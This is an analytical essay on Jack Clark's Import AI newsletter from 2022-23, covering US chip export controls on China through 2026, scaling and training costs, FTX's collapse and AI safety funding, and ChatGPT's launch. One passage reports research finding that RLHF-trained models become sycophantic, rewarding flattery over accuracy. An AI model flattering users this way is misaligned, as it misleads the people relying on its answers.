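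Clark's bet about AI also appears in Allen's analysis. Allen took the rule as a sign that the administration believed "the hype" about what AI would become.

### How much scale matters

Restricting chips makes most sense if models keep improving as they get larger and are trained with more compute, and Clark was inclined to think they would. In issue 300 he described PaLM-SayCan, a Google robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. A language model rates which actions would be useful for the task, the robot's own software rates which ones it can carry out from its current position, and the robot picks an action that scores well on both. Google replaced the system's language model, FLAN (137 billion parameters), with PaLM (540 billion). With PaLM, the robot chose the right sequence of actions 84% of the time and completed it 74% of the time, making half as many errors as it had with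 FLAN.

Clark took this as evidence for the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with more compute eventually beat methods that rely on human cleverness. PaLM beat FLAN even though only FLAN had extra training in following instructions. But Google pointed out that PaLM had learned from a broader and better dataset, so some of the gain may have come from the text rather than the model's size.

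Issue 301 covers a survey of 480 people in natural language processing, 72% of whom thought the field focused too much on scale. Clark labeled this result "Scaling won't work", which overstates it, because someone can think a method is overused and still think it works. Most respondents did reject the idea that scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field. Yet 57% thought recent research had brought the field closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability. Clark worried that the two camps would become something like religions.

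That October, Clark reported mixed evidence on whether larger models perform better. In issue 305, he described work at Goethe University in which game-playing programs improved predictably as their networks grew. A week later, he covered DeepMind's Perception Test, on which people scored 91.4 and a model with 3 billion parameters scored 36.1 on questions about videos. Larger models seemed to do worse. Models have since improved enormously with bigger training runs, so the doubters underrated scale. But developers also changed their training methods over those years, so size doesn't explain all of the improvement.

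### The price of GPT-3

Meanwhile, it was getting cheaper to train models as good as older ones. In issue 304, Clark reported that Mosaic, a start-up selling training software and computing, could train a model of GPT-3's quality for about $450,000. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train in 2020. Mosaic attributed the savings to better hardware and software, and to training a smaller model on more text.

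A common rule of thumb shows how much the smaller model saves:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Mosaic's model had 30 billion parameters and, at the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, would need 600 billion tokens.

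| Model | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Mosaic's model | 6 × 30 billion × 600 billion | 1.08 × 10²³ |

Mosaic's model therefore needed about a third of the compute. Clark gave its size as 30 billion parameters in one sentence and 38 billion in another, but Mosaic's prices fit the smaller number better. Mosaic charged $2.5 million, 5.6 times the price of this model, for one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The larger model needs 5.4 times the compute of a 30-billion-parameter model, but only 3.4 times that of a 38-billion-parameter one.

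The price is also believable. Nvidia's figure of 24 days on 1,024 A100s for a model of GPT-3's size comes to about 590,000 chip-hours. A third of that is roughly 200,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on the same 1,024 chips, so Mosaic was charging a little over $2 per chip-hour.

This limits what export controls can do. A Chinese laboratory that had bought a thousand A100s before the order could reproduce GPT-3's performance in just over a week, and each improvement in training methods would let it do more with those chips. Controls on new chips have more effect on anyone trying to build the next, larger model. Clark noted in the same item that training at the frontier still cost millions, and it soon cost much more. In a later issue, on the open model DBRX, he wrote that companies like Amazon were spending close to $100 million on single training runs and looking ahead to runs of $1 billion,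 or 40 and 400 times Mosaic's highest price. He now saw two frontiers, a closed one and an open one that cost perhaps a tenth as much.

### Two possible ways round

Clark twice pointed to developments that might weaken the controls. The first was CodeGeeX, a code-writing model from Tsinghua University, which its developers trained on 1,536 Huawei Ascend 910 chips. In issue 304 he found the use of so many non-Nvidia processors "pretty interesting" in light of the ban. By the same rule of thumb, training CodeGeeX's 13 billion parameters on 850 billion tokens took about a fifth of GPT-3's compute. That is a substantial training run, and the model performed about as well as Salesforce's CodeGen, a comparable American model.

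It showed that Chinese-designed chips could train a useful model, but not that China could keep making them. Allen recalled that earlier American sanctions had devastated Huawei's chip design business and forced it out of the market for several years, and the October rule used similar methods against others.

The second was GPT-JT, which Together trained over internet links of one gigabit a second, thousands of times slower than the links between A100s. At that speed, sending one copy of a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 47 minutes. Ordinary training exchanges comparable amounts of data repeatedly, so Together had to find ways for the machines to communicate much less.

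In issue 311, Clark suggested that China might not need the best chips if it could pool ordinary ones across a country of more than a billion people. He called this "food for thought" and acknowledged that nobody knew whether the method would work for large models. GPT-JT had only 6 billion parameters, and Together had built it from an existing model, GPT-J, rather than training it from scratch. It came close to much larger models at classifying text, but that doesn't show that it matched them in general.

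### The controls in late 2026

The US government tightened the controls, then loosened them, and has now tightened them again. In October 2023 the Biden administration moved to stop sales of the altered A100 and H100 chips that Nvidia had made for China (Fortune (2023)). In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for another chip, the H20, and Nvidia said it expected a $5.5 billion charge. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that thought Tencent had very likely broken the supercomputer restrictions by installing H20s in a facility for training a large model. The group also suspected the Chinese developer DeepSeek of a similar breach.

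After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and in January 2026 the government began considering applications case by case. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 and is more powerful than the A100. Allen had expected Washington to keep its limit fixed while the rest of the world moved ahead, but for a time Washington changed the limit instead.

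By then Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but Beijing was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In 2022, a cluster of 4,000 A100s had impressed Clark. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not say why or for how long.

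The critics can claim that some of this vindicates them. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had cornered the Chinese market and that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia. But Chinese chips hold that market partly because the Chinese government keeps competitors out, so their sales are weak evidence of their quality. Chinese companies also still wanted American chips and faced growing demand for computing power. Four years on, Clark's bet that American chips were better looks sound, though the bet he left out looks much weaker.

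Chinese models are not far behind American ones, as GLM-5.3's hacking skills show. It is hard to say how much wider the gap would have been under strict controls, because Chinese developers had several legal ways to get advanced American chips during those years, including buying the A800 and renting machines abroad.

The US now also controls computing that Chinese companies rent. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, mostly exempting American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access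 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as closing a way around the limits on shipping chips. Allen had warned about Chinese-owned data centres abroad in 2022, but his concern was smuggling.

Chinese developers' continued interest in renting American chips in other countries suggests that decentralised training, including Clark's idea of pooling ordinary chips, has not yet replaced large clusters of fast, closely linked chips. If these developers could train leading models on scattered hardware at home, they would have much less reason to rent abroad.

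## The FTX collapse and the release of ChatGPT

Clark returned to the chip controls several times that autumn but wrote nothing about the collapse of FTX, which had supplied most of the money in Anthropic's latest funding round. No issue from 309 (14 November 2022) to 321 (21 March 2023) mentions the exchange. Clark also gave ChatGPT little attention at first. In the two weeks after its launch, he mentioned it twice, in a note under a story and in a news item about a website that had banned its answers.

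### FTX and its Future Fund

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held its customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, and FTX secretly lent it billions of dollars from customers' deposits. In early November, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had issued. The rival exchange Binance then said it would sell its holding of the token, the price fell, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

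Bankman-Fried was a follower of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members think that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. His FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). Much of this went to work unrelated to AI, including $10 million to HelixNano, a vaccine start-up. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that about $32 million, or a fifth of the total, went to AI safety between February and August.

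The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing. In an open letter, they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably fail to pay many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

Many groups also had to return grants they had received after 11 August, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators recover certain payments made in the three months before the filing. A researcher who had already spent a September grant on rent could end up in debt.

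*How FTX's collapse impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. Of this, $500 million was the investment in Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so roughly matches the estimate of the Future Fund's safety grants. The larger loss was future funding. At $32 million in about six months, the fund was on course to give some $64 million a year to AI safety. Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder in the field, gave about $46 million in 2023.

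Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, filled part of the gap. It recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers or find new work, and supported affected organisations through separate grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mostly on the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023. Several new grantmakers appeared that year. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the commitments of four of them at $8.5 million to $9.7 million but did not establish how much of this was additional money. Tallinn was the main funder of one of the new grantmakers, Lightspeed Grants, so at least some of the money came from an existing donor.

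AI safety did not run out of money after FTX collapsed, but it still depended on a few donors. The funding overview estimates that the field received $111 million in 2024, 57% of it from Open Philanthropy.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

Anthropic raised $580 million in the round that Bankman-Fried led. It kept the $500 million from FTX, and the shares passed to the administrators of the bankrupt exchange, who sold them in two parts in 2024 for a total of about $1.3 billion. The administrators used the proceeds to help repay FTX's creditors.

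Clark was therefore a co-founder of a company whose main recent investor had just failed amid allegations of fraud, and in the autumn of 2022 nobody knew who would end up with the shares. He gave no reason for leaving the story out. The newsletter regularly covered other companies' finances, including Stability AI's funding in October, the weapons company Anduril's in December and the software start-up Adept's in March.

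By contrast, Jeremy Kahn, who edited Fortune's weekly AI newsletter, called the collapse the week's biggest AI story in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022). He feared that safety research would lose students as well as money if effective altruism fell into disrepute. Further down the newsletter, he covered the study of bias in image generators that Clark had put at the top of issue 309 the day before.

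Clark discussed safety funding only once in this period, in a July reply to Bharath Ramsundar, who wanted alignment money spent on American chip factories in case China invaded Taiwan. Clark agreed that the factories badly needed more money, but saw no need to choose, since the two had different funders. After FTX collapsed in November, this separation also looked like a weakness, because a field with its own small group of donors can lose much of its income when one of them goes bankrupt.

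### What Clark had written about ChatGPT's ingredients

OpenAI released ChatGPT free to the public on 30 November. It had used RLHF to train a model from its GPT-3.5 series for conversation. Five weeks earlier, in issue 307, Clark had written that models trained with RLHF were "way, way better" than others at most tasks, and that training on more text, as in DeepMind's Chinchilla, brought another large gain.

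Clark was responding to CarperAI's plan to combine the two in a model that anyone could download. The group's partners included Hugging Face, Stability AI and Scale, a company that supplies training data. Clark expected the result to be "far and away" the most capable language model on the open internet, because existing open models such as OPT and BLOOM had been trained on too little text or without human feedback.

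CarperAI was slow to deliver. In issue 319, in early March 2023, Clark was still waiting for a fully open model and wrote that he was staring "pointedly" at CarperAI and Stability AI. In April the two released StableVicuna, a chatbot trained with RLHF, but they built it on Facebook's LLaMA, whose licence ruled out commercial use.

By then, others had found a cheaper way. Researchers at Stanford University used one of OpenAI's commercial models, text-davinci-003, to generate examples of instructions and good answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on them. The result, Alpaca, cost about $600, of which $500 went on OpenAI's answers and $100 on training. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model won 89 times. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 321*, said only that the performance "superficially" seemed close, and a test on short instructions cannot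 establish more than that. But Alpaca showed that a small group could copy much of the behaviour of a model trained with human feedback without collecting any feedback itself. Clark had correctly predicted that such models would spread, but he had expected someone to train one from scratch.

In issue 307, Clark had named his own company, Anthropic, among the labs that kept such models to themselves. Anthropic disclosed in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Clark was therefore comparing models while his company had a chatbot that his readers could not try. The newsletter first mentioned Claude early in 2023, in a list of language models in issue 317.

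He also acknowledged a weakness in the technique. In the notes to a story in issue 313, the first of 2023, he cited Anthropic's own research on the tendency of models trained with RLHF to become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. People rate answers partly by how much they like them, so the training can reward flattery as well as accuracy.

### The overhang and the chatbot

Clark's other preparation for ChatGPT was his argument about capability overhang. His best evidence that autumn was the Google experiment in issue 308, in which PaLM improved by training on its own most confident answers. Google had PaLM answer each question several times and used the most common answer to judge confidence. PaLM's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Clark reported that it also improved on types of question that its extra training had not covered.

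The gain suggests that PaLM already had the ability, since the only new material came from PaLM itself. However, the method helps only where the model is usually right, because it also reinforces the mistakes the model usually makes.

Clark published a cruder but more vivid comparison the following March, in issue 320. He asked two models for a short story about sentient clocks in the style of Jorge Luis Borges. OpenChatKit, an open chatbot with 20 billion parameters that was trained to follow instructions, wrote about very angry brass and copper clocks with distinct personalities. Facebook's OPT, with 175 billion parameters and no such training, wrote repetitively about whether it was a clock. Clark acknowledged that a more careful prompt would have produced a much better story from OPT.

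One prompt is weak evidence, but it illustrates how OpenAI had made language models easier for ordinary users. With ChatGPT, people could get good work out of a model by simply asking for it, which had previously taken some skill with prompts.

Two days before the launch, in an issue 310 item about interactive demos attached to research papers, Clark wrote that a demo was worth "about ten thousand words" or an hour of talking. ChatGPT was a demo of the technology he had been describing for months, and anyone with a web browser could use it.

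### The first fortnight

On 5 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users. The same day, Kevin Roose of The New York Times called it the best chatbot yet released to the public.

Issue 311, published the same day, has news items on Apple, Anduril and distributed training. It mentions ChatGPT only among the inspirations for its closing story, but that story is a better guide to Clark's reaction to ChatGPT than any of the week's news items. In the story, set in 2034, a man spits into a device to prove he is human before he can enter a network reserved for people. He plays in an all-human gaming league and talks to his therapist without the therapist's AI assistant. On the ordinary internet, he has to pay for protection from programs designed to capture his attention. Clark added in a note that the rich will always have a retreat, while the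 poor have to live with the most experimental technology.

In March, he explained the thin coverage by telling readers that OpenAI's releases got so much publicity that he could add little. That was certainly true of the news that ChatGPT existed, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving out his opinion, since few journalists had followed RLHF for as long as he had.

### Generated text and shared resources

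The first news item on ChatGPT came in issue 312, on 13 December. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, had temporarily banned answers written with the chatbot. Its administrators said that too many were wrong, and that spotting the errors often required a close reading by someone who knew the subject. Users had posted thousands of these answers, and the volunteers who checked them could not keep up.

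Clark saw the posting of generated answers as a "tragedy of the commons", in which people damage a shared resource because each gains from using it while everyone shares the harm. Someone could post a generated answer in seconds and perhaps earn credit on the site, while a volunteer might need several minutes to find the mistake. Clark compared the effect to climate change, and the people posting the answers to miners tipping waste into a river. He added that the systems might be better than humans in a few years.

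Clark made an earlier form of the argument in issue 307, when he wrote about Copilot, a tool from Microsoft-owned GitHub that suggests code to programmers. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, was preparing to sue over it. Copilot had learned from public code, much of it licensed on condition that users credit the authors, and it produced code without the credits. Butterick also thought that Copilot would draw programmers away from the communities that had written the code. Clark worried that such tools could "starve the commons" in this way, and also poison them if generated code went back into the public supply and lowered its quality.

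In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs reported that activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch. They measured the fall against similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and against mathematics forums, where it was less useful. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the site was losing more than simple or repeated questions.

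The same study found no significant change in how other users rated the quality of posts. This is only weak evidence against the worry about poisoning, because the site had banned generated answers almost at once, and quality might have fallen without the ban.

Other examples in Clark's newsletter suggest that generated text doesn't always do harm. PaLM improved by training on its own answers, and Alpaca was trained on answers from an OpenAI model. In issue 299, Clark described a code-completion model that Google had trained on its internal code. Accepted suggestions from the model already made up 3% of new code at Google and were added to the same codebase. Engineers accepted or rejected each suggestion, which Clark thought would protect the code from a gradual decline. In all these cases, somebody checked or filtered the material, or took it from a stronger model. Stack Overflow also had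 people checking answers, but they were unpaid and had limited time.

As chatbots give fewer wrong answers, posting their answers in public does less damage. But people then have even less reason to ask questions on public sites, where the replies would also help others with the same problem. Clark's caveat about future systems therefore addresses only the damage from wrong answers, not the loss of public questions and replies.

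Butterick and other lawyers filed the Copilot suit against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022. In 2024 the judge dismissed most of it, including the claim that Copilot unlawfully removed copyright information, but let a claim over open-source licences go ahead. The plaintiffs appealed. The ruling did not settle whether training on public code is fair use, which Clark had considered an open question in October 2022.

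A victory would have addressed only part of his concern. The Stack, a 3.1-terabyte dataset of code that Hugging Face and ServiceNow published that autumn, also addresses only part of it. They chose code with permissive licences and let programmers ask for their work to be removed. This gives programmers more say over training, but those who consent may still stop visiting the forums.

Clark was much less sympathetic to the International Conference on Machine Learning's January 2023 ban on papers containing text written entirely by language models. In issue 314, he compared the policy to a witch hunt, because nobody could enforce it reliably and people could use it to accuse authors they disliked. Both objections also apply to Stack Overflow's ban. The best argument for treating the bans differently is that Stack Overflow already faced thousands of bad answers, while the conference was guarding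 against problems it had not yet seen.

### The first full treatment

Through the winter Clark mentioned ChatGPT in passing, as a source of spam websites in issue 315 and as a target of right-wing complaints about bias in issue 318. In issue 319 he wrote that it had raised awareness of AI in most developed economies "in a significant, irreversible way". He compared this to the effect in China of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

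Clark first discussed an OpenAI chatbot model at length on 21 March 2023, when he wrote about GPT-4, ChatGPT's successor model. He argued that GPT-4, like GPT-3, had a capability overhang, since neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything it could do. He called the uses people had found so far "the comparatively dumb ones". The overhang also meant that nobody knew the full range of possible misuse.

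He was more interested in GPT-4 as a form of political power. A single company controlled the weights of a system that could do much office work, and it rented out access on its own terms. He wrote that ChatGPT had already changed education permanently. He compared GPT-4 to a refinery owned by one of the early oil giants, whose power eventually provoked governments to break up monopolies, and he expected a similar reaction to AI.

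The next item in the issue supports the comparison with an estimate by James Phillips, a former adviser to the British prime minister, that OpenAI was using at least 25 times as much computing power to train one model as the whole British public sector possessed. Clark was perplexed that governments were doing nothing. The argument applied equally to Anthropic, which had begun offering Claude to customers a week earlier, but Clark mentioned neither the company nor its chatbot in the issue.

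In December 2022, Clark reported a McKinsey survey in which 50% of respondents said their organisations used AI, down from a peak of 58% in 2019. He was surprised that adoption was so slow. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users.
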